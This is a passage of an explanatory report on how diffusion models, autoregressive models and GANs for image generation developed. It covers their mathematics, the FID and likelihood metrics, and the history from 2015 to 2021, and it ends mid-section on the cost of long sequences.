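# Diffusion models, language models and image generation: how long AI methods take to mature across modalities

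## Generative models, modalities and what counts as a mature method

Diffusion models are machine-learning systems that generate images, sound, molecular structures and other data by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) proposed them when other methods made better pictures. In 2020 a revised version matched the best image generators, and by 2022 diffusion was used in DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and Imagen, the best-known systems for turning a written description into a picture. Over the same years language models, which write text by predicting it piece by piece, grew from tools for translation into general-purpose systems. Diffusion systems adopted components from language models, and researchers also tried piece-by-piece prediction directly on images. Together, these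 histories show how long an AI method takes to become good at one kind of data, or modality, and how long it takes to reach another.

A generative model learns the probability distribution of its training data and draws new samples from it. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* explains this with an image of two grey pixels. Each pixel has a shade from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so the image is a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. The points for many such images form clusters. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar shades, so most points would lie near the diagonal. The probability distribution can be pictured as a surface above the plane, high where the points are dense and low where they are sparse. Sampling means picking new points at random, more often where the surface is high, and each new point is a new image.

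A computer could store the surface for two pixels, since there are only 65,536 possible images. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image, the size used in the popular CIFAR-10 photograph collection, has 3,072 colour values, and the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. No table can hold that many probabilities, so a generative model has to represent the surface indirectly, through a neural network. The main families of models differ in how they do this.

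### How each family produces a sample

An autoregressive model produces data one piece at a time and predicts each piece from the pieces before it. The chain rule of probability justifies this: the probability of two pixels together equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. For a sequence of any length,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

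The rule is exact for any ordering of the pieces. Images have no natural order, so *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) goes row by row, and within each pixel takes red, then green, then blue. At every position the network outputs a probability for each of 256 possible shades, and the program draws a shade from those probabilities. The whole image is available during training, so the network can process all positions in parallel. Generation is slow because a 32-by-32 colour image takes 3,072 draws in sequence, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

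A generative adversarial network, or GAN, never writes down a probability at all. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, paired two networks. A generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a given image came from the real data. Training pulls them in opposite directions:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

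Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. After training, only the generator is needed, and it produces a finished image in one pass, which makes GANs fast. Their weakness is in training, because if one network gets too far ahead of the other, the generator can map many different random inputs to the same output. A GAN trained on many kinds of animals might then produce only dogs.

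To generate an image, a diffusion model starts with pure static. A network estimates the noise in it, the program removes a little of that noise, and the cycle repeats until a picture is left. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) uses 1,000 of these cycles, each of which updates every pixel at once. During training, the program adds known amounts of noise to real images, and the network learns to estimate the noise that was added. In the two-pixel example, sampling starts with a point from a round cloud and moves it in small steps towards the diagonal where the real images lie.

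*Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026) also includes the family of variational autoencoders, which dates from 2013. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Its samples tend to look blurry, but its compression step later became a standard part of diffusion systems.

### Tokens, transformers and U-Nets

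The families above are methods because each specifies what the network predicts and how samples are generated. The network's architecture is a separate choice, and several methods can use the same one.

A token is one unit of the sequence that a model processes or predicts. In text, it is usually a word or part of a word. In images, it can be a single colour value, but sequences of those quickly get long, so many systems first convert the image into a coarser code. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes the usual method. A network turns the image into a grid of vectors, each vector is replaced with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and the index of that entry becomes a token. An autoregressive model can then predict the tokens in order, and a decoder turns them back into pixels.

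The transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built it around attention in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Attention lets each position in a sequence draw information from the others. Every token gets a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one token's query with another's key sets a weight, and the token's new representation is the weighted sum of the values. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) explains that, for text prediction, a mask blocks later words so that the network predicts each word only from earlier ones. Without the mask, the same network can process a whole image at once.

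The U-Net is older. *U-Net* (2015) introduced it for marking out structures in biomedical images. The first half of the network alternates convolutions (small filters that slide across the image) with steps that halve the resolution and double the number of feature channels. The second half reverses this, and at each level it also receives a copy of the matching feature map from the first half, which restores fine detail. The output is a map with a value for each location, which suits diffusion because the network must estimate the noise in every pixel.

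### Two scores that disagree

To say when a method became competitive, one needs a score. Researchers have mostly used two for images, and they measure different things.

Likelihood asks how probable the model makes real images that were not in its training data. The usual unit is bits per dimension,

$$-\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x),$$

where $D$ is the number of colour values. Lower is better, and the figure has a concrete meaning: it is the number of bits per colour value that an ideal compression program based on the model would need. Guessing uniformly among 256 shades costs 8.00 bits. The best model of van den Oord and colleagues reached 3.00 on CIFAR-10, which would shrink an image from 3,072 bytes to about 1,150. A GAN offers no such number, and a diffusion model usually gives only an upper limit.

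Good likelihood does not guarantee good pictures. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) proves this with a mixture that draws 1 sample in 100 from an excellent model and the other 99 from white noise. Compared with the excellent model alone, the mixture lowers the probability of any real image at most a hundredfold, a loss of about 6.6 bits. Spread over the 3,072 colour values of a 32×32 image, that is 0.002 bits per dimension, too little to notice in a results table. Conversely, a program that stores its training images and outputs them with imperceptible changes produces perfect pictures but has a terrible likelihood on new ones.

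Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, scores the pictures themselves. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. They ran the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs, and took the numbers from one of its last layers. They then computed the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of those numbers for each set and measured the distance between two bell-shaped distributions with those values:

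$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert m-m_w\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big),$$

where the subscript $w$ marks the real images. Lower is again better. When Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, FID rose steadily with the damage, while the older Inception Score wavered or even moved the wrong way. FID became the standard.

The faults of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) are well documented. The score depends on sample size, and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) warns that using fewer than about 50,000 images can inflate it. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) scored real ImageNet photographs as if a model had made them and got 4.13 with 10,000 photographs, 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000. Leading generators now score in that range, so small differences between them mean little.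 The score also depends on the reference images. Ho and colleagues reported 3.17 for their diffusion model against the CIFAR-10 training images, the standard practice, and 5.24 against the test images. *FLD+* (2024) notes that resizing and compressing the files can also change the result considerably.

A deeper problem is that FID compares only the averages and spreads of features from a network trained on ImageNet. *Cursive* (2026) reports a demonstration by Chen in which unrecognisable images, optimised to match those statistics, scored better than real photographs. In ordinary use the distortions are milder, but they can understate the quality of diffusion models. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites work by Stein and colleagues in which diffusion models' faces did worse on FID than in human ratings. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) notes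 that extra computation per sample can make images visibly sharper while worsening their FID on the COCO photograph collection.

A comparison by Vashist and colleagues bears on when diffusion models overtook GANs. On ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL, a strong GAN, has an FID of 2.09 and the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 has 1.92, so the two look about equal. On the researchers' own measure, the distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, the GAN scores 76.17 and the diffusion model 58.00, with lower better. The same table includes a comparison that doesn't rely on their new metric. It applies the Fréchet formula used in FID to features from a more recent vision network, and the gap is even wider, at 318 against 109. Much of the apparent tie in FID therefore comes from its older Inception features.

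Bits per dimension and FID can rank the same models in opposite orders, though lower is better for both. In the results that Ho and colleagues compiled for CIFAR-10, an autoregressive model called Gated PixelCNN has 3.03 bits per dimension and an FID of 65.93, while their diffusion model has at most 3.75 bits and an FID of 3.17. They traced most of their model's bits to details too fine for people to perceive. FID is therefore the better guide for generating pictures when the gap is this large, but not necessarily when it is only a few tenths.

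### Dating a method

Four dates describe a method's career in a modality:

- first statement: someone publishes the method for that kind of data;
- first competitive result: it comes close to the best existing methods on a test the field accepts;
- overtaking: it beats the previous best method;
- wide use: products or everyday research depend on it.

A lag is the time between two of these dates, and it is meaningful only if both are specified. Diffusion for images took five years to go from first statement in 2015 to first competitive result in 2020. A lag can also span modalities, for instance from a method's overtaking date in text to its overtaking date in images.

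A method can overtake its rivals in the paper that introduces it, as the transformer did in machine translation. Vaswani and colleagues reported an English-to-German score of 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which was more than two points above the best earlier systems. A poor metric can shift the apparent date by years. Goodfellow and colleagues supported their first GAN with a Parzen window estimate, which builds a smoothed distribution around a model's samples and checks how well it fits test data. The GAN scored 225 on handwritten digits. Theis and colleagues later tabulated the same score for the 2015 diffusion model (220), real data (243) and a simple clustering method (313). A test that ranks clustering above real data can't show when a method matured. Taken at face value, it would make diffusion competitive in 2015.

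For text, this report uses the dates of the transformer language model for comparison. The transformer appeared in June 2017. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), trained on 300 billion tokens. It could do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining, an ability that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) calls mostly absent in GPT-2. These dates cover the transformer and its scaling, but next-token prediction is older. Van den Oord and colleagues cite recurrent networks that predicted text character by character in 2011.

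### What can move from text to images

A method can mature within one modality without outside help, as GANs did between the blurry faces of 2014 and the StyleGAN portraits of 2018. Method transfer applies the same generative method to a new kind of data. OpenAI's first DALL·E, in 2021, is a clear example, since it generated pictures token by token with a transformer, much as a language model generates sentences. Component transfer moves part of one method into a different method. Tselepi and colleagues give the example of the diffusion transformers of 2023, which replace the U-Net with a transformer but still work by removing noise. The 2020 model of Ho and colleagues had already borrowed on a smaller scale, with a U-Net that included self-attention and the transformer's position encoding.

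Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took the idea of diffusion models from non-equilibrium statistical physics, which describes processes such as ink spreading through water, not from language models. Their paper mentions autoregressive models only as related work. When people say that the success of text models moved to images, they may mean that next-token prediction started to produce pictures, or that diffusion systems gained a text encoder and a transformer. These developments happened at different times and have different requirements in a new domain. Next-token prediction needs data that can be turned into a sequence of tokens, while a borrowed text encoder is useful only where a working generator already exists.

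Even the transfer of a method between modalities has no clear starting point. In 2016, a year before the transformer was introduced, van den Oord and colleagues applied recurrent networks to pixels, citing the networks' record on handwriting, text and translation. DALL·E later added the transformer, a far larger scale and a text prompt to an approach that image researchers already knew.

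## 2015 to 2020: diffusion goes from a neglected idea to competitive images

Flexible probability models are usually hard to compute with. A bell curve is easy to fit and sample from, but it cannot describe photographs. A neural network that gives every image a positive score could describe almost anything, but turning those scores into probabilities requires dividing by their sum over all possible images, which no computer can calculate. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues designed their 2015 diffusion model to avoid this trade-off. It turns noise into data through many small steps, usually 1,000 for images, each simple enough to compute exactly.

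### The 2015 algorithm

The forward half of the algorithm destroys an image. At each step $t$ the program shrinks every pixel value slightly towards zero and adds a little Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve:

$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\mathcal N\big(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big).$$

The right-hand side is a Gaussian with mean $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1}$ and variance $\beta_t$ for every pixel, where $\beta_t$ is a small number that sets how much noise the step adds. Multiplying by $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$ keeps the values from growing. If they start with variance 1, the scaling reduces it to $1-\beta_t$ and the noise adds back $\beta_t$. After enough steps, nothing of the image remains, and the result is a draw from the same Gaussian whatever the starting image.

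Generation runs this chain backwards. To undo a step exactly, one would have to know how probable every slightly cleaner image is, which depends on the whole data distribution. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues relied on a result that the mathematician William Feller published in 1949. If the steps are small enough, the reverse of a Gaussian step is also Gaussian, so a network only has to supply its mean and variance:

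$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=\mathcal N\big(x_{t-1};\ f_\mu(x_t,t),\ f_\Sigma(x_t,t)\big).$$

Small steps make the approximation good. They are also the reason the chain has to be long.

Training should make real images probable under the reverse chain. That probability is a sum over every noisy path that could end in the image, which is again too much to compute, so they maximised a lower bound on its logarithm:

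$$\mathbb E[\log p(x_0)]\ \ge\ C-\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbb E\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)\,\big\|\,p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big].$$

$C$ depends only on the noising schedule. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are equal. During training the program has the original image $x_0$, so it can calculate the exact distribution of slightly cleaner images that could have led to $x_t$. The network receives only $x_t$ and learns to match that distribution as closely as possible. Both distributions are Gaussian, so the divergence has a simple formula. This turns learning a distribution over images into regression, the routine task of fitting a function to known targets.

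The 2015 paper also applied the scheme to discrete data, namely strings of zeros and ones. Each forward step has probability $\beta_t$ of replacing a given bit with a fair coin flip, and the network learns the probability of each bit in the reverse step. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested this version on 20-bit strings in which every fifth bit is a one. Only five such strings exist, so a perfect model has a log likelihood of $\log_2(1/5)$, or −2.322 bits per string. Theirs reached at least −2.414 after training with 2,000 steps. Text is also discrete, but they tried no discrete data larger than these strings.

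Their networks were small. Modeling a spiral of points in the plane took only 16 hidden units and 40 steps. The network for most images averaged the input down to several resolutions, ran convolutions at each one, enlarged the results and added them together. The network for handwritten digits had only fully connected layers. The image collections were also modest: digits, the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-10, tree bark, and "dead leaves", artificial pictures of overlapping discs that share some statistics with natural scenes.

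The model set a record on the dead leaves dataset, with a log likelihood of 1.489 bits per pixel against 1.244 for the previous best (higher is better). It could also fill in missing parts of an image without retraining. When Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues cut a 100×100 pixel hole in a photograph of bark, the model continued a crack across the hole.

### Why few people took it up

The first pictures were so poor that, as Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine, one had to squint at them and think, "that colored blob looks like a truck". He was excited because none of his earlier models had produced so much structure, but he doubts that others were. GANs made better images in one pass, whereas the diffusion model had to run its network 1,000 times. Its main advantage was that it did not get stuck on a subset of the training images, as GANs can, but that mattered less to people comparing pictures.

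Some work on the idea continued. In slides from 2017, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 samples from their own model alongside samples from a GAN, a recurrent network called DRAW and a newer, related model called "infusion". In 2020, Ho and colleagues cited infusion training and one other related method from 2017, but they knew of no demonstration that diffusion models could produce high-quality samples.

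### Score matching, a separate route to the same place

Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his adviser Stefano Ermon arrived at nearly the same method from a different starting point. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, trained a network to estimate the slope of the probability surface instead of its height. This slope is the score,

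$$s(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x),$$

a list of numbers, one per pixel value, that shows which small changes would make the image more probable fastest. The sum over all possible images drops out, because dividing a probability by a constant shifts its logarithm by the same amount everywhere and leaves the slope unchanged.

Fitting a network to the score is called score matching, and Aapo Hyvärinen had proposed it in 2005. His version requires derivatives of the network's outputs that are too expensive for large images. In 2011 Pascal Vincent found a cheaper one, denoising score matching. Take a clean image $x$ and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to get $\tilde x=x+\sigma\epsilon$. For this pair the score has a simple formula,

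$$\nabla_{\tilde x}\log q(\tilde x\mid x)=-\frac{\tilde x-x}{\sigma^2}=-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma},$$

so the target is the added noise with its sign reversed and its size rescaled.

A network can predict the random noise in an image by estimating an average. Bain Capital Ventures' *Diffusion Without Tears* explains that many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, each with its own noise, and that the best prediction is the average of those possible noises, weighted by probability. That average depends on which images are common in the training data. Vincent proved that it gives the score of the noisy distribution.

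Given the score, a procedure from physics called Langevin dynamics produces samples. It starts anywhere and repeats a small move uphill plus a random jolt:

$$x\leftarrow x+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,s(x)+\sqrt{\eta}\,z,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. With small steps and enough of them, the points end up distributed according to $p$.

The plain version fails on images for two reasons, which Song and Ermon identified. First, photographs occupy only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, and the score is undefined outside it. When they trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the loss fell and then fluctuated irregularly. It converged when they added almost invisible noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Second, Langevin dynamics can misjudge the relative sizes of clusters separated by empty regions. On a toy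 distribution with a fifth of its points in one cluster and four fifths in another, it got the proportions wrong even with the exact score, because the score inside one cluster doesn't depend on how many points lie in the other.

They addressed this by using many noise levels. Heavy noise spreads the clusters until they overlap, so the score is informative everywhere, and light noise preserves detail. One network learned the scores for ten levels, from a standard deviation of 1 down to 0.01. Sampling took 100 Langevin steps at each level, from heaviest to lightest, for a total of 1,000 runs of the network. This method is very close to a diffusion model, but Song told Quanta Magazine that he had not been aware of diffusion models. He learned of the connection when Sohl-Dickstein emailed him after the paper came out.

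On CIFAR-10, the model had an Inception Score (an older measure where higher is better) of 8.87, the best at the time for a model trained without class labels. Its FID was 25.32. SNGAN, a GAN from 2018, had scores of 8.22 and 21.7, so the new model was better on Inception Score but worse on FID. Anyone who counts score-based models as diffusion could reasonably date the first competitive result to 2019 instead of 2020.

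The method did not yet work on larger images. In *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models*, Song and Ermon (2020) attributed much of the problem to the noise levels. The median distance between two CIFAR-10 images is about 18, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 hardly connects them, and a sampler that starts near one group of images tends to stay there. They tested this on a mixture of 10,000 bell curves, each centred on a real image, using exact scores to rule out training error. With a largest noise level of 1, the samples were 10.12 apart on average, compared with 17.78 for the real images. Raising the largest level to 50 increased the average distance between samples to 18.65. A higher maximum noise level, more closely spaced levels and a running average of the network's weights together took the method from 32×32 pixels to 256×256.

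### The 2020 model, step by step

Jonathan Ho had recently finished his doctorate at Berkeley when he noticed that Song's results could improve the 2015 model by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. He, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel kept that model's noising chain but changed what the network predicts, how training weights its errors, and the network's architecture. Researchers usually call their model DDPM, after the paper's title.

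**Jumping to any noise level.** Write $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$. Two forward steps give

$$x_2=\sqrt{\alpha_2}\big(\sqrt{\alpha_1}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_1}\,\epsilon_1\big)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_2}\,\epsilon_2 .$$

The two noise terms are independent, so their variances add up to $\alpha_2(1-\alpha_1)+(1-\alpha_2)=1-\alpha_1\alpha_2$. The same argument applies to any number of steps. With $\bar\alpha_t=\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$,

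$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The program can therefore produce a training example for step 500 in one calculation, without simulating the 499 steps before it.

Ho and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and let $\beta_t$ rise in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. Take a light pixel with value 0.8. Multiplying out the schedule gives the following:

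| Step | Share of signal variance left ($\bar\alpha_t$) | The 0.8 becomes | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

Halfway through the chain, the noise is already more than four times as large as what is left of this pixel. A single pixel is then nearly worthless as evidence of the original image, but a large patch of light pixels is still detectable because the noise averages out across it. The network works on large patches in the middle of the chain and on single pixels near the end of generation.

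**Predicting the noise.** The 2015 bound asks the network for the mean of $q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)$. That mean is a weighted average of the clean image and the noisy one. Ho and colleagues solved the jump formula for $x_0$ and substituted the result, which gives

$$\tilde\mu_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon\Big).$$

Everything here except $\epsilon$ is known when the model generates an image. The network, now written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, can therefore estimate just the noise, and the rest can be calculated. Apart from a scale factor, the noise is also the target of denoising score matching, so the two lines of research had been training networks for the same task.

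**Simplifying the loss.** With the variance of each reverse step fixed, the terms of the bound become squared errors in the noise, each with its own weight:

$$\frac{\beta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the fixed variance. Under the schedule above, and with $\sigma_t^2=\beta_t$, the weight at step 2 is about 50 times the weight at step 500. Training on the full bound therefore puts heavy emphasis on removing noise that people can hardly see. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights:

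$$L_{\text{simple}}=\mathbb E_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\ t\big)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

One round of training is then very short:

1. Pick a training image $x_0$ and a random step $t$ between 1 and 1,000.
2. Draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mix it with the image by the jump formula.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error of its noise estimate.

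To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise $x_{1000}$ and counts down from $t=1000$ to 1, each time computing

$$x_{t-1}=\hat\mu_t+\sigma_t z .$$

Here $\hat\mu_t$ is the mean $\tilde\mu_t$ from the formula above, with the network's estimate in place of the true noise $\epsilon$. The program draws fresh noise $z$ at every step except the last, where it adds none.

The pixel from the table shows why this takes so many steps. Suppose the noise at step 500 was −0.5, which puts the pixel at −0.26, and the network estimates the noise as −0.4. Solving for the clean value in a single step would give 0.46 instead of 0.8, because dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{500}}=0.28$ magnifies the error. The sampler instead moves the pixel by about 0.003 and adds new noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The network then makes a new estimate from the whole updated image, so later steps can correct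 early mistakes. Large features take shape before the details do.

### What improved the pictures

Ho and colleagues ran an ablation on CIFAR-10, training several variants with one part removed or swapped at a time. In the table below, "mean" is the 2015 target $\tilde\mu_t$.

| Network predicts | Variance of reverse steps | Loss | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Learned | Full bound | 23.69 |
| Mean | Fixed | Full bound | 13.22 |
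| Mean | Fixed | Unweighted | Unstable |
| Noise | Learned | Full bound | Unstable |
| Noise | Fixed | Full bound | 13.51 |
| Noise | Fixed | Unweighted | 3.17 |

Noise prediction did not help by itself. Under the full variational bound, it scored an FID of 13.51, against 13.22 for predicting the mean (lower is better). Dropping the bound's weights while predicting the mean made training unstable. The large gain required both changes together. Using fixed variances instead of learned ones, a less celebrated change, nearly halved FID.

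The simplified loss made likelihood slightly worse, at 3.75 bits per dimension against 3.70 for the full bound. To measure how many of those bits describe invisible detail, Ho and colleagues imagined sending an image to a receiver in the order the model generates it. After 900 of the 1,000 steps, the receiver has used 0.12 bits per dimension and can reconstruct the image with a typical error of 12 shades out of 255. The last 100 steps require another 1.66 bits and reduce the error to about 1 shade. Removing that remaining error takes a further 1.97 bits. Nearly everything that makes a picture recognisable is therefore in the first 0.12 bits, about 3% of the total, so training strictly for likelihood puts little weight on getting it right.

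Diffusion models and GANs scored similarly on small images. The best competing GAN was StyleGAN2 with ADA, a technique that randomly alters the training images so that the discriminator can't simply memorise a small collection. The first version of the ADA paper, from June 2020, reported an FID of 3.26 without class labels and 2.67 with them. Ho and colleagues' score of 3.17 was only 0.09 better than the unlabelled result. They trained each final model only once and reported its best FID during training, so such a small lead is weak evidence that their model was better.

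GANs were still ahead at 256×256 pixels. On LSUN photographs of churches, the diffusion model scored 7.89 and StyleGAN2 scored 3.86 (lower is better). On cats, the scores were 19.75 and 6.93. On bedrooms, a larger diffusion model scored 4.90 and the original StyleGAN scored 2.65. These results support 2020 as the year of diffusion's first competitive result, but not as the year it overtook GANs. Diffusion was also slow, taking five minutes to generate a batch of 128 images at 256×256 on hardware similar to eight V100 graphics cards.

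Likelihood improved less from the 2015 model than it appears. Ho and colleagues list the older model at up to 5.40 bits per dimension, but that number seems to be on a different scale. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reported 5.4 bits per pixel as a log likelihood, where higher is better, for images rescaled to variance 1. Their baseline figure implies that each "pixel" consists of three colour values. CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 64 shades, so the 2015 result converts to roughly $\log_2 64-5.4/3=4.2$ bits per dimension. By that estimate, likelihood improved by about half a bit per dimension in five years, while the samples went from coloured blobs to near parity with the best GAN.

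### Why it took five years

The mathematics of the chain was complete in 2015, and Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues already used 1,000 steps, so neither the mathematics nor the chain's length explains the delay. Other possible causes are the network, the training objective, computing power and how much attention researchers gave the method.

The choice of network clearly mattered. In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues treated the network as interchangeable, noting that a wide range of function-fitting techniques would work, and in their 2017 slides they labelled it a "black box". Ho and colleagues adapted their network, a U-Net, from PixelCNN++, an autoregressive image model. They added self-attention and group normalisation, which keeps values inside the network in a stable range. The U-Net was published in 2015, while self-attention and group normalisation came into use in 2017 and 2018.

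The top row of the ablation shows roughly how well the old method would have performed with only the network changed. It combines the 2020 network with something close to the 2015 recipe (a predicted mean, learned variances and the full bound). Its FID of 23.69 is near that of SNGAN in 2018. The settings were tuned for the final model, so the older recipe might have scored better with its own tuning. These papers don't include the opposite test, the 2015 network with the 2020 loss, and the 2015 model has no published FID for comparison.

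A better objective was also necessary, and it could have arrived earlier. Improving FID from 23.69 to 3.17 took no extra data and no larger network. Denoising score matching dates from 2011, four years before the first diffusion model, and Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues cite Hyvärinen's original score matching method in a list of related techniques. Researchers had not yet noticed that score matching and diffusion belonged together.

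Song and Ermon's 2019 model had a denoising loss and a network based on the U-Net, but its FID was 25.32, which suggests that a network and an objective were still not enough for competitive images. Ho and colleagues attribute their advantage partly to the noising process. Theirs shrinks the image as it adds noise, so the network always receives values in the same range. It also leaves almost no trace of the image at the last step, so generation starts from the kind of noise the network has trained on. Their sampler's step sizes follow from the noise schedule, whereas Song and Ermon had set theirs by hand. This explanation is consistent with Song and Ermon's conclusion in 2020 that their largest noise level had been far too small.

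However, part of the gap between 25.32 and 3.17 may be an artefact. Other researchers noticed that a final denoising step with no added noise often improves the FID of score-based models considerably without visibly changing the images. Ho and colleagues' sampler includes this step, which the 2019 sampler lacked.

Limited computing power is a weak explanation for the delay in generating good small images. The CIFAR-10 model has 35.7 million parameters and trained in 10.6 hours on the equivalent of eight V100 cards. If the cards of 2015 were ten times slower, training on eight of them would have taken four and a half days. Finding the right design takes many such runs, which would have slowed the work but hardly stopped it. Computing power is a better explanation for the delay with large images. At the speed Ho and colleagues report, the standard 256×256 bedroom model needed almost 13 days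 on the same hardware, or about four months on cards ten times slower.

Attention is harder to measure. Song did not know of the 2015 paper, which shows that it had not reached even people working on almost the same problem. By 2019 interest in the general approach was growing. Song lists the paper with Ermon as an oral presentation at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in the top 0.5%. In 2020 Song was an intern at Google Brain, where Sohl-Dickstein was one of his hosts. Later that year they and four co-authors published a framework that covers both methods as special cases.

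But researchers neglected diffusion partly because its pictures were poor, so neglect can't be an independent cause of the poor pictures. Ho told Quanta Magazine that he needed great-looking samples to get the community's attention, and he and his colleagues did most of their tuning for sample quality on CIFAR-10. Denoising score matching also went eight years before anyone made good images with it, which suggests that the missing technical pieces held back both lines of work.

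That choice of target may also have mattered. FID did not exist until 2017, and Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues trained for likelihood and judged their model mainly by it. A researcher in 2015 who tried the simplified loss and looked only at likelihood would have found 3.75 bits instead of 3.70 and had good reason to go back to the full bound.

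## 2016 to early 2021: next-token prediction applied directly to images

Next-token prediction achieved good likelihoods on images years before diffusion did. In January 2016, ten months after the first diffusion paper, van den Oord and colleagues reported 3.00 bits per dimension (lower is better) on CIFAR-10 for a network that predicts one colour value after another. In their comparison, the best earlier method scored 3.47 and the 2015 diffusion model scored 4.20. By 2020, diffusion had only reached 3.75. In the five years after the 2016 result, researchers moved the pixel-by-pixel approach to a transformer, then to the exact design of GPT-2, and finally added a text prompt. Their main difficulty throughout was the length of the sequences.

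### Pixels treated as words

The 2016 network treats each shade of red as a separate category, much as a language model treats each word. Nothing in its design indicates that shade 51 is close to shade 52. This worked better than the usual alternative, which was to predict a smooth curve over the shades. On validation images, the version with 256 separate categories scored 3.06 bits and the smooth-curve version scored 3.22, where lower is better.

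Van den Oord and colleagues built three networks, and those that could use more of the finished part of the image made better predictions. The best one is recurrent, meaning that it carries a running memory from position to position. It moves along the diagonals, so each prediction can draw on everything above and to the left. A second recurrent network, which works row by row and uses only a rough triangle of pixels above the current one, scored 3.07. The third, PixelCNN, which stacks ordinary convolutions and uses a fixed-size window, scored 3.14.

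Recurrent networks are slow to train because each memory state depends on the one before. PixelCNN processes all positions at once during training, using masks that set to zero the weights on pixels it has not yet generated. Five months later, *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) introduced Gated PixelCNN, an improved version that matched the recurrent network's good likelihood in less than half the training time. Its FID was poor, at 65.93.

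Samples at 64×64 pixels had less overall structure than those at 32×32. Van den Oord and colleagues also tried generating a small image first and then a larger one conditioned on it. The results looked more coherent, although the likelihood was about the same.

### The cost of long sequences

A transformer seems well suited to this problem because attention connects each position directly to every earlier one, however far away. But full attention compares all pairs of positions, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

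| Image | Positions in the sequence | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32, every colour value | 3,072 | 9.4 million |
| 64×64, every colour value | 12,288 | 151 million |
| 64×64, one colour code per pixel | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 256×256, every colour value | 196,608 | 38.7 billion |
| 256×256, as a 32×32 grid of learned codes | 1,024 | 1.05 million |

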